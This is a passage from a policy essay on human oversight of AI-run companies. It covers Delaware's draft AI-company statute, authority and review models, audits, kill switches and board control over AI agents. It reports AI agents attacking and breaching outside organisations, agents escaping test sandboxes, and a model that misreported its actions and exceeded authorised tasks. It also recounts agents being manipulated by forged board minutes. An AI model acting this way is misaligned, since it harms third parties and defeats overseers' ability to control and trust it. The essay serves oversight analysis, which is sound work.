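| Creditors and business partners | Can refuse to deal | Complain, sue, enforce the duty to provide capital | Creditors apply to the court |
| Legislature | Passes the act | Amends it | Repeals it or lets it expire |

The Secretary of State could order the AIC's dissolution if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the member had broken the law, gone beyond the approved test or harmed the state's interests. The member could appeal to the committee, which the Secretary of State chairs, but could not then challenge the committee's decision in court.

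Under the draft, the member would also have the sole power to start a lawsuit to enforce the AIC's rights. The *Fortune* announcement wrongly described an AIC that could sue at the agent's direction.

No entry in the table requires a human to approve an action before the agent takes it. People set up the AIC and can intervene after something has gone wrong. A member might add an approval rule to the operating agreement, such as requiring a human signature on every contract over $50,000. The agent would have to obey the agreement, but the agreement cannot alter the section that makes the agent the manager. A court would have to decide whether an approval rule alters that section.

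Some of the member's powers are also less secure than they look. The draft gives the member no explicit power to dismiss the agent, although the member appoints it and may change its abilities and training. An operating agreement could apparently remove the member's power to dissolve the AIC, because the draft doesn't list that power among the protected grounds for dissolution.

### Could one AIC own another?

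The draft is stricter than the model LLC law when a company has no members. An AIC must dissolve when it has no member, and the operating agreement cannot override that rule, so Bayern's method would fail. The draft also bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC.

That second rule has a gap. An ordinary Delaware LLC may be the member of an AIC, and the draft doesn't restrict who may own the LLC. Two AICs could therefore each own an LLC that is the other's member. Both AICs would have a permitted type of member, yet no human would own any of the four companies.

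During the trial, officials would have good chances to prevent this. They would see each application, which must name a human contact, and could refuse it or require human ownership. But the loop could still form after approval, because the draft regulates the sale of a member's interest in an AIC but not the sale of the company that is the member. If anyone noticed, the Secretary of State could still dissolve both AICs as contrary to public policy. A permanent law without a sandbox would lose those safeguards.

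Legislators could easily close the gap by requiring a human at the end of every chain of ownership, or by letting a company be a member only if it has a human on its board.

### Would the owner still watch the agent?

Limited liability means owners can lose what they put into a company but normally not their other property. This encourages investment, but it also makes some bad risks attractive. Suppose an AIC with $1 million of capital has a 95 per cent chance each year of making $200,000 and a 5 per cent chance of causing $20 million of damage. On average, the business costs society $810,000 a year. But a member that can lose only the $1 million still expects to gain $140,000, so it has little reason to pay for closer supervision.

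Ordinary companies have the same problem, but their managers have personal reasons to be careful. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an analysis by the Canadian law firm Fasken, reports critics' argument that managers have consciences and can lose their jobs or reputations, or go to prison. An AI agent has no career to protect, so if it replaces the managers, the member may be the only person left with something to lose.

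Some of the draft's provisions, however, would give the member a reason to monitor the AIC. The member would be liable if it used the AIC for fraud or for conduct that it should have known was illegal, or if it allowed business that it should have known was outside the AIC's purpose. Because of the "should have known" standard, a member could not protect itself simply by leaving the logs unread. But an agent can also cause a great deal of harm through careless work within the AIC's purpose, and the member would normally not be liable for that harm.

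The duty to provide capital might change this completely. The member must add money whenever the AIC needs it to remain adequately capitalised, and creditors may enforce that duty. After the $20 million accident, the AIC's liabilities would far exceed its assets, so the draft, read literally, would make the member contribute at least $19 million. But the draft also makes the AIC alone liable for its debts, and after dissolution claimants can recover from the member no more than the assets the member received. A court would have to reconcile these provisions, and its decision would strongly affect how much reason the member has to watch the agent.

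Even the strict reading has a limit, because during the trial the member would itself be a company whose owners have limited liability. A claim for $19 million is worth little against an LLC that has $500,000, so the member's capital may matter as much as the AIC's.

### The dispute over the proposal

The sponsors' main argument is that AI-run business is coming anyway. In Fasken's summary, they argue that regulators need to observe such companies to write good rules, and that the business may move offshore if American states do nothing. Patibanda-Sanchez denies that the aim is to shield anyone. She says the state wants to define who is liable when an agent misbehaves, according to WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'*. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that a state so dominant in company law would be "irresponsible to ignore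 this".

Norm Ai (2026) adds that the modern corporation and the public benefit corporation, which pursues a social purpose alongside profit, were also controversial before businesses adopted them widely. The comparison is weak because it leaves out any legal forms that deserved the criticism they received, and because neither of its examples replaced managers with software.

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem". He has a point, because the owner of an ordinary LLC can already let an AI agent run the business and keep limited liability. The AIC would add one protection. Courts sometimes hold an owner liable for a company's debts because the company was merely the owner's tool, and the draft would bar that argument against a member if the AIC had enough capital when the harm occurred. In exchange, the AIC would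 have to meet capital and record-keeping rules that ordinary LLCs don't face.

Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, thinks that is a bad deal for the public. In TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*, he predicts "an overly generous liability shield" that lacks a well-developed justification. Frank Burns, a Democrat in Delaware's legislature, told Delaware Public Media that the proposal would encourage businesses to use riskier models. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia objects that the state has no overall plan for harm AI-run companies might cause, and that outsiders can't tell whom officials would admit.

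Reports of AI agents escaping from test environments sharpened the criticism. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee responsible for the draft, replied that those were technical sandboxes, not legal ones, and that the two differ as a firewall differs from a fire code. He is right about the terms, but the legal sandbox also relies on technical control, because each applicant would have to swear that it can technically shut down its agent.

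The June draft doesn't require three safeguards that people have described, though later versions or the committee's rules might. Krista Griffith, a legislator on the subcommittee, says that an attorney would review the agent's logs. Fasken describes limits encoded in the agent and a check before each activity.

Secrecy is another complaint. Government Technology reported that when the work began, Callahan promised to involve the public from the start. Yet Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, notes that the proposal would exempt from Delaware's freedom-of-information law many of the records that companies submit to regulators. The sandbox committee would have to publish a final report, but outsiders could not check it against most of the evidence.

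Money may be part of Delaware's motive. Fasken reports that company fees and taxes bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and that Texas and Nevada are luring companies away. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so raising that income by 1 per cent would take 20,000 of them. A trial under a committee won't produce that many AICs, but a permanent law might.

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House oversight committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, about the state's proposal on AI-run companies. He worried that it could "protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility" for reckless acts. He also feared that hidden interests might use the rules to lock out competitors, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency on AI-run companies*. He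 asked for documents going back to January 2025, including officials' AI chat logs, by 9 November. Meyer replied publicly that Delaware would wait until "the political winds die down".

Comer will soon lose the committee. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of the House on 3 January 2027 and decide whether the inquiry continues. Burns, who shares some of Comer's worries, has said that concern about AI isn't partisan. He also warned that Delaware could lose its entire incorporation business if the federal government took over corporate law.

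By 19 November nobody had introduced the draft as a bill. In late October the full AI Commission still had questions about it and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature. Legislators return in January 2027 and could take it up then. Because the draft imposes a tax, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house.

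## Can the people in charge know enough, and act fast enough, to use their authority?

The logistics company's directors would probably meet their legal duty of oversight by reading reports the agents wrote. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why sensible directors might also approve nearly everything the agents propose, even though they could refuse any of it. A boss who knows less than her subordinate but expects him to want roughly what she wants usually does better by accepting his proposal than by choosing without his knowledge.

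### The arithmetic of approval

In the model, a principal and an agent must choose one of several projects that look alike until someone investigates. The principal's favourite would earn her a profit of *B*. Some of the others would do serious damage, so neither party wants to pick at random. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*. They favour the same project with probability *α*. In the simplest version, the agent's favourite earns the principal nothing if they favour different projects.

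An informed principal picks her own favourite, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent is informed, it recommends its favourite and she approves, so the agent decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before subtracting the cost of her own investigation, the principal can therefore expect to gain

[*E* + (1 − *E*)*eα*]*B*.

Suppose the logistics company's chief executive can examine 1,000 of the 100,000 daily decisions well enough to judge them, so *E* = 0.01. This assumption is generous, because an eight-hour day would give her 29 seconds for each. If the agents are informed 95 per cent of the time, they decide 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94 per cent, of cases. Her gain then depends mostly on *α*.

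| Share of decisions she can judge | Gain if *α* = 0.5 | Gain if *α* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.48*B* | 0.86*B* |
| 10% | 0.53*B* | 0.87*B* |
| 50% | 0.74*B* | 0.93*B* |

Raising *α* from 0.5 to 0.6 would bring her 0.57*B*, which is more than she would gain by inspecting ten times as many decisions with *α* at 0.5. To reach 0.86*B* by inspection alone, she would have to inspect about 73,000 decisions a day.

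When the overseer is badly outnumbered, her right to overrule the agents matters far less than whether they want what she wants. If she gave up that right and everyone went on investigating as before, she would lose only where both sides were informed and disagreed. That loss is *Ee*(1 − *α*)*B*, or about 0.005*B* when *α* is 0.5. Raising *α* from 0.5 to 0.9 would gain her nearly eighty times as much.

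Trust also reduces checking. The gain from being informed about one more decision is (1 − *eα*)*B*, which falls from 0.525*B* when *α* is 0.5 to 0.145*B* when it is 0.9. A chief executive who believes her agents are well aligned therefore has good reason to check less, which makes her less likely to find out if she is wrong.

### Where the example misleads

Some decisions matter more than others, and Aghion and Tirole allow for this in a version of their model with many decisions. If the 1,000 largest decisions account for 60 per cent of the value and the chief executive judges all of them, her gain with *α* at 0.5 rises from 0.48*B* to 0.79*B*. Executives already work this way when they look closely at a merger and leave delivery routes to the dispatcher.

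But some policies depend on small decisions. A single booking with an unsafe carrier might cost $400, so she wouldn't see it if the decisions sent to her were chosen by value. Thousands of such bookings would still defeat the board's resolution to stop using unsafe carriers.

The principal can also design the reports she gets. The model distinguishes hard information, which she can verify without effort once she has it, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. A weighbridge ticket is fairly hard, and a forecast of next year's demand is soft. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the projects would lose money, an uninformed principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent supplies hard information that rules that project out. Formal authority then lets her demand proof as well as overrule, and the figure of 0.005*B* doesn't include the value of being able to demand proof.

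But agents can shape reports too. In the model, the agent chooses which of its findings to pass on, and it doesn't always gain from a better-informed boss. It helps her investigate only if *β*, the share of its own benefit that it would still get from her favourite project, is greater than *e*, the probability that the agent is informed. For an agent that is informed 95 per cent of the time, *β* would have to exceed 0.95. An AI agent trained to cut costs could likewise have a reason to leave safety scores out of a summary.

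The basic model also assumes that the agent's preferred choice never harms the principal, so the stakes of a wrong approval are low. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that an agent might sometimes choose something very bad for the principal, and that she should then keep formal authority. A $50 million accident could outweigh the gains from months of good pricing. The right to overrule protects against such cases only if somebody notices them in time.

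Aghion and Tirole find that a company does best when its bosses are somewhat overloaded, because human subordinates put less effort into proposals that the boss is likely to reject. This part of the theory fits AI poorly, since AI agents presumably don't need that encouragement. An automated company therefore has less reason to leave its overseers short of time.

The chief executive's small sample is also more useful than the formula implies, because she can use the 1,000 decisions she inspects to draw conclusions about the other 99,000. If she picks them at random and judges them correctly, she can estimate *α* to within about three percentage points. She could then retrain or replace the agents before approving much more of their work. She would still miss most rare failures, since a fault that affects one decision in 100,000 would appear in her sample only about once every 100 days.

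### Chief executives who ask the board less often

Directors have even less time than the chief executive, and they learn much of what they know from her. Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, argue that AI can give her less reason to share what she knows. In their model, a human chief executive finds a possible deal and tries to assess it. If she can't, she may ask the board for help. The board gives good advice, but her question reveals that she is probably less able than a typical replacement, and an independent board might fire her.

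She asks only if

(*s* − *κ*)*w* ≥ *πJ*.

Here *s* is the board's chance of solving the problem, *κ* is the AI's chance, *w* is her bonus for success, *J* is the value she puts on keeping her job, and *π* is the chance that the board is tough enough to replace her. Ferreira and Li call *π* the board's monitoring intensity. The left side is the extra bonus she can expect from asking the board instead of the AI. The right side is what she can expect to lose by admitting that she needs help.

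In the paper's numerical illustration, *s* is 0.6, *w* is 0.04 and *J* is 0.048. Without AI, she asks for help as long as *π* is no higher than 0.50. An AI that solves a fifth of the problems she can't solve herself lowers that limit to 0.33. The AI also makes her more likely to earn the bonus, so shareholders can offer a smaller one, and a smaller bonus makes the board's help less valuable to her. Shareholders then do best with a monitoring intensity of 0.28. They choose a friendlier board because she wouldn't ask a tougher one for help.

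In an article for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Ferreira gives the example of a chief executive considering an acquisition. She might once have asked directors early on about its strategic fit and risks. With AI producing summaries and scenarios for her, she may involve them later, so they see less of how she reached her decision.

Directors can use AI too, but in the model this only partly makes up for the loss. With the same numbers, the board's chance of solving the problem would have to rise from 60 to 92 per cent to bring monitoring back to 0.50. Ferreira doubts that AI will help directors more than chief executives, because chief executives use it daily and most independent directors work part-time.

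In the model, AI that lets the board discover the chief executive's difficulties by itself makes no difference, because shareholders have already chosen a board friendly enough that she reports them voluntarily. Ferreira and Li say this would change if the board could get proof that she had withheld something and write penalties for withholding information into her contract.

This result is theoretical, without data on real boards, and it depends on a human chief executive who fears losing her job. A software chief executive might have no such fear, and the board could order it to send every record. In that respect full automation might make the board's position easier, though directors would still have to read the records. The result also depends on the board giving better advice than the AI. Once that stops being true, even an honest human chief executive has little reason to ask the board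 for advice.

### What happened to review when output tripled

The best evidence on whether people can review AI's work fast enough comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. Output per developer roughly doubled after ten months, but review did not keep up.

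| Measure | Before the push | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | Baseline | 3.1 times the baseline |
| Number of people reviewing | Baseline | 1.5 times the baseline |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

About half of all pull requests got a human approval without any comment, both before and after. On these figures, the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. This happened because the reviewers had twice as much to review. They still had the authority to reject a change, and competition need not have given the company any reason to want less checking.

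Software quality doesn't seem to have fallen much, at least at first. Developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The AI reviewers may have been good enough, or the problems may not have appeared yet.

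The company had unusually generous AI budgets, so its experience is probably near the upper end of what other firms would see. But other research found effects in the same direction. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites work finding that many AI-written pull requests get no review, and that people often steer the agent instead of examining its code independently. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-written code, so each check of AI's work may take more of people's time.

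The AI laboratories, whose staff should be best able to check AI's work, have similar trouble. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that AI writes at least 75 per cent of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They argue that the volume of AI's work could overwhelm human overseers long before any of it becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Selsam's remark is an anecdote, but the figures from He and colleagues support the argument, because their reviewers were engineers who could have understood the code with more time.

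Code is also relatively easy to oversee, because each change leaves an exact record, and developers can test it before using it and usually undo it. The logistics company's directors would have to judge prices, insurance claims and drivers' safety records, and they could assess many of these only after the truck had left.

### When a decision can't wait

Aghion and Tirole also work out when a boss should approve a proposal without investigating it. In their example, a project earns money from the moment she approves it until a rival product makes it obsolete. Delay costs her income but gives her time to discover that a different project would be better. If she would need an hour on average to understand the proposal, and interest is negligible, she should approve at once whenever the opportunity lasts less than *α*/(1 − *α*) hours, which is one hour if *α* is 0.5 and nine hours if it is 0.9.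 If a freight quote expires in 30 minutes, she should approve it unread in both cases.

Overseers can intervene after approving something, but software can do a lot of damage before they succeed, as it did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. In late July a technician installed new trading software on seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers and missed the last one. When the market opened on 1 August, old code on that server began sending orders without keeping track of how many it had already filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

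Knight's managers were at work during the trading and had the authority to stop it, but they didn't know what was wrong. According to a 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. During the crisis, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly. That made the old code run there too, and the losses grew.

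The affected account had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The SEC's market access rule already required brokers to have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital thresholds. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under that rule.

European rules that have applied since 2018 require a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel all of its unexecuted orders at once. Its monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. The firm must also count how often a strategy repeats and shut it off automatically after a set number of repetitions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

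Such limits let people use their authority in advance, so nobody has to understand the problem as it unfolds. The logistics company's board could likewise cap the total value of new contracts per hour, or block any carrier that falls below a given score in a public safety database. A similar cap on total refunds would cover cases where many refunds each stay within the individual limit but add up to a large sum.

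The method works best for activities that are easy to count and fairly safe to stop. A trading firm that halts its own orders mostly gives up some trades, though it may be left with risky positions. The logistics company's board can't halt every agent without stopping every delivery, so it would need narrower stops, such as one that freezes new contracts but lets trucks already on the road finish their trips. Counters also won't detect a plausible but mistaken plan to expand into the wrong country.

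Incidents at the AI laboratories in 2026 suggest that discovering a problem can take far longer than 45 minutes. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in incidents dating back to April. Anthropic may have noticed some of these incidents well before disclosing them, so discovery took at most about four months.

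Serious incidents at two laboratories can't establish a typical delay, and a company might notice an ordinary billing error much sooner. Still, both laboratories employ many people who understand these systems. At the logistics company, agents would make about 3,100 decisions in 45 minutes and 700,000 in a week. Chin and colleagues list indicators that arrive late and too little time to react among the ways to lose control. A monthly safety report could be entirely accurate and still reach the board after the agents had made three million decisions.

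### Could AI auditors keep the overseers informed?

AI can read as fast as it can write, so the board could appoint separate AI auditors to examine all 100,000 decisions, explain the important ones in plain language and raise an alarm within seconds. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this would raise *E*. If auditors could properly inform the chief executive about 80 per cent of decisions, her gain with *α* at 0.5 would rise from 0.48*B* to about 0.90*B*, which is more than she gets from well-aligned agents she hardly checks.

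This reply has some support. AI reviewers covered most of the code at the company that He and colleagues studied, and quality did not visibly collapse. Auditing can also be easier than doing the work. For example, an auditor can notice that the chosen carrier has lost its licence without having to find the cheapest safe one.

But an overseer still has to deal with what the auditors find. If 1,000 of the day's decisions were wrong, and the auditor caught 90 per cent of them while falsely flagging 1 per cent of the good ones, it would raise 900 correct alarms and 990 false ones. That is nearly twice as many as the chief executive can look into. She would probably let the auditor settle most of them, and much of the agents' real authority would then pass to the auditor. This could be an improvement if the auditor's aims are closer to hers than the agents' are, which they might be, since nobody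 rewards the auditor for cutting freight costs.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 89 per cent checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid. The results do not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling a heavy workload, but they are correlations, and interviews suggest that teams with too much to review may turn to AI for that reason.

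AI auditors help much less if they share the working agents' faults. In the example of 1,000 wrong decisions, an auditor that misses one in ten lets 100 through if its mistakes are unrelated to the agents' mistakes. A second auditor of the same quality, with unrelated mistakes of its own, cuts that to ten. But if half of the agents' errors come from a blind spot that every auditor shares, perhaps because the company built the agents and auditors on the same model, one auditor lets through all 500 of those errors and 50 of the rest. A second auditor reduces the total only from 550 to 505, and a hundred more would never bring it below 500. Every auditor would approve those 500 wrong decisions, and their agreement would look very reassuring to the people in charge.

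Using models from different developers should help, though models that learned from similar data may still make similar mistakes. The auditor also needs evidence that the agents didn't write, such as the government's inspection database, the bank's own statements or a photograph of the truck at the loading dock. If the agents falsely record that a carrier passed its safety inspection, an auditor that reads only the company's records will accept the entry, even if it uses a very different model.

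The board can also test an auditor by having someone plant 200 known errors among the day's decisions and counting how many the auditor reports. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar proposal for AI laboratories, in which staff check whether their oversight systems would catch an AI instructed to sabotage research. Planted errors can reveal a shared blind spot only if the person planting them thinks of the right kind of error.

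Bodkin and colleagues also want to test people, through comprehension audits in which the staff responsible for a piece of AI research would explain it to independent auditors without help from AI. If nobody could explain an important part, the laboratory would have to pause any release that depended on it. The auditors could use AI to prepare, but would have to conduct the meeting and reach their verdict relying on their own understanding.

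A fairly small number of audits can be enough. If people failed to understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If they failed to understand 5 per cent of it, the same chance would require 90 audits. But the method works only if somebody inside the company ought to understand the work, and a fully automated company has no researchers or managers to question. An auditor at the logistics company could only ask the chief executive and the five directors to explain, without their software, why the company uses the carriers it does.

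## Would an all-AI staff carry out the board's orders?

Suppose the logistics company's directors do understand what is going wrong and vote to dismiss the chief executive. The vote ends her legal right to run the company, but someone still has to lock her accounts, take instructions from her successor and keep the trucks moving. Boards at OpenAI in 2023 and at Arm China in 2020 dismissed a chief executive and then couldn't get employees to cooperate.

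### Two dismissals that went wrong

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. A non-profit controlled the company, so no shareholder could vote the directors out. Four of the six directors made the decision without the other two, Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman.

By the end of Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. By then, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join him at Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. One signatory, Ilya Sutskever, was a director who had voted to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

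Investors wanted Altman back too, and the employees stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. But the directors could not replace 700 people, and OpenAI would have been worth little without them. A law firm later reviewed the episode and concluded that the board had acted within its discretion.

Arm China's board voted 7–1 to remove the company's chairman and chief executive, Allen Wu, but he stayed in his post. TechNode (2022) reports that an investigation had found he failed to disclose conflicts of interest. Arm China is a joint venture that sells the British firm Arm's chip designs in China. When the dispute became public in June 2020, Arm owned 49 per cent and investors led by the Chinese fund Hopu held the rest, according to Caixin (2020).

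Wu had the company seal, a stamp that lets its holder bind a Chinese company to agreements. SemiAnalysis' *The Semiconductor Heist of the Century* explains that recovering the seal and the business licence required a slow legal process in which Chinese courts would have had to side with a foreign shareholder's choice of executive. Wu also reportedly hired security staff who kept Arm's executives and the venture's own directors out of the building, according to eeNews Analog's *ARM moves to regain control in China, clear path to IPO*. Arm was also unable to audit the venture, which it partly owned.

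The stalemate lasted more than 22 months. On 28 April 2022, Arm China's new leadership filed papers with the Shenzhen market regulator replacing Wu with Liu Renchen as the company's legal representative. Pan, a reporter for the *South China Morning Post*, wrote that the Chinese government had apparently helped. The next day Arm (2022) announced that the board had unanimously appointed Liu and Eric Chen as joint chief executives. As legal representative, Liu could reportedly obtain a new seal.

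Even then, Arm China's official WeChat account posted a statement that rejected the change and included a letter supposedly signed by more than 430 employees, according to International Business Times' *Arm China Opposes Board's Move To Oust CEO*. Wu's side published the letter, so it is hard to know how freely people signed. *Battle for Control of Arm's China JV Rages On* (Li, 2022) reports that Wu denied ever being fired.

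OpenAI's directors lost because their staff could leave. Arm China's directors had the votes, but Wu had the stamp, the building and the official registration. The directors got the company back only after a government office changed its records.

### The logistics company dismisses its chief executive

The logistics company's directors vote 4–1 to dismiss the chief executive for ignoring their resolution on unsafe carriers. She replies that the meeting was invalid and stays in her job. None of the 10,000 AI agents will threaten to leave for Microsoft, as OpenAI's employees did after its board fired Sam Altman in 2023. Whether the agents obey the board or her depends on arrangements that somebody made months earlier, possibly without considering a dismissal.

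If she set the systems up herself and nobody else prepared for this, the position might look like this.

| Who | Position after the vote | What they can do that morning |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Entitled to run the company and appoint her successor | Send messages, telephone suppliers, go to court |
| Dismissed chief executive | No right to give orders | Rewrite the agents' instructions, lock others out, approve payments |
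| AI supplier | Has a contract with the company | Cut off every agent |
| Cloud company that hosts the systems | Has a contract with the company | Suspend or reset the main account, once it knows who represents the company |
| Bank | Follows the list of people authorised to sign | Hold payments while it checks the list |
| Court | Can decide who holds office | Order her to hand over the passwords, after a hearing |

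Her administrator password gives her control of the company, as the seal did for Wu. Whoever has the password can change what the agents do, and no public registry will issue the directors a new one. They have to persuade the cloud company that they speak for its customer, while she tells it that they don't. If that takes three days, the agents will make 300,000 decisions under her instructions. In that time, she could sign long contracts with the carriers the board wanted to drop.

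The agents also may not rank the board's instructions first. AI developers generally train their models to put the developer's own rules above those of the business that deploys the model, and the business's rules above requests from users. In practice, the models treat whoever writes their standing instructions as the business. If those instructions give the chief executive the last word, the agents may give an email from the board's chair no more authority than one from a customer.

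Telling the agents to obey any board resolution they receive would be worse. When *Wall Street Journal* reporters tested the AI-run vending machine in their office, one gave the agents forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the AI chief executive's powers. The agents eventually accepted the minutes and stopped charging for snacks.

A safer method uses digital signatures, which a computer can check mathematically. The company could give each of the five directors a key and set the software that grants access to its accounts to accept any order signed with at least three keys. The four directors in the majority could then cancel the chief executive's access and appoint her successor within minutes. Two directors alone could not take over the company, and the board could still act if two keys went missing. The check has to run in the access software itself so that it works even if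 an agent misreads the order. The keys also become a new target for theft, since a thief with three of them could run the company.

If the directors couldn't cancel her access immediately, freezing new contracts would at least keep her from committing the company to new deals while deliveries continued.

AI gives a board its largest advantage when the board needs to replace staff. OpenAI's directors could not have hired 700 people by Wednesday. The logistics board, once it had the accounts and records, could start fresh copies of the same agents with new instructions that morning. The copies would have no friendship with the old chief executive and no shares to sell. But if the fault lay in the model rather than in her instructions, every copy would have it too, and the company would need a different model that could already do the work. It could prepare by giving another supplier's agents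 5 per cent of the decisions (5,000 a day) and occasionally giving them a larger share for practice.

A board that had made these preparations could remove its chief executive more easily than either of the human boards could. An unprepared board might face something worse than Wu's occupation of his office, because the dismissed executive would still have a full AI staff, which could keep working throughout the dispute without tiring.

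### The supplier outside the company

The AI supplier can stop the agents even if the company's directors object, so the supplier's managers and contracts are a means of control outside the company. A dispute between OpenAI and SpaceX shows how this might work.

SpaceX bought Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI, in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the final date (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). It also refused to provide new models in the meantime. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because other Elon Musk companies had broken them. Its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after the acquisition.

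The notice gave Cursor 76 days. Its business would probably have survived, since it also offered models from other developers. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) added that programmers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts. A logistics company whose agents all ran on one supplier's model would be much more exposed, because the same notice would give it 76 days to replace its whole staff.

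OpenAI never carried out the threat. It extended Cursor's access when the deadline came, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that also opened its Astra models to more developers. The agreement included stronger protections on how SpaceX could use the models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), which uses Cursor's new name, Grok Build. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* says OpenAI did not explain the reversal, and reports speculation that it wanted the revenue before listing its shares.

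The threat may have won OpenAI those protections, though neither company has published enough detail to tell whether they are substantial. It showed that a supplier can pressure a customer without switching anything off. The episode also suggests that a supplier may hesitate to cut off a large customer, even one it distrusts, because doing so costs it money.

The supplier could help the logistics board enforce its decisions. A contract could name the directors as the final authority over the account and require the supplier to lock out a dismissed executive. But if she disputed the vote to dismiss her, the supplier would have to decide whom to believe, and it might favor whichever side promised to renew the contract. The supplier's managers answer to their own shareholders, and the logistics company's shareholders can't vote them out.

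A company can avoid depending on an AI supplier by running a model that anyone can download. Nobody outside the company could then switch off the agents remotely, except perhaps the cloud company whose computers they ran on. That protects the board from a capricious supplier, but it also means the model's developer couldn't cut off a dismissed chief executive who still had the passwords.

### Staff who never refuse

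Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and ordinary workers to cooperate. If AI could do all of those people's work, a leader would not need to win them over. They worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to the head of an institution, and about secret loyalties built into a system during training. They write mainly about the seizure of states, but they count the leaders of AI companies among those who might attempt it.

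The argument also applies to smaller abuses. Suppose one of the unsafe carriers' trucks kills somebody, and the chief executive wants to alter the inspection records. With human staff, she might need ten people to help or keep quiet. If each had a 10 per cent chance of refusing or telling somebody, and they decided independently, the chance that all ten would cooperate would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Ten copies of one AI agent would probably all respond the same way. If the model had a 10 per cent chance of refusing, her chance of success would be about 90 per cent, and with a model that never refused it would be 100 per cent.

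Real employees influence one another, so the figure of 35 per cent overstates the protection they give. Still, employees exposed 17 per cent of the alleged frauds at large American companies that Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Auditors exposed 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 per cent. Fully automated firms would have no employees to expose fraud, and the AI agents that replaced them might write the records the auditors read.

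Human staff can also refuse orders for bad reasons. If the Arm China letter was genuine, several hundred employees supported an executive whom the board had removed over conflicts of interest. OpenAI's staff overturned a lawful decision by directors whose duty was to a charitable mission, when many of the staff stood to make money from the company's success. Anyone who thinks those directors were right might prefer staff who could not quit.

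So an obedient AI staff strengthens whoever can give it orders, honest or not. At the logistics company, it helps the board enforce its safety resolution, but it also helps a dishonest chief executive hide a death.

### Staff who exceed their instructions

All this assumes that the agents follow instructions. OpenAI had doubts about that when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks people had authorised without checking back.

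Along with these faults, the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles.

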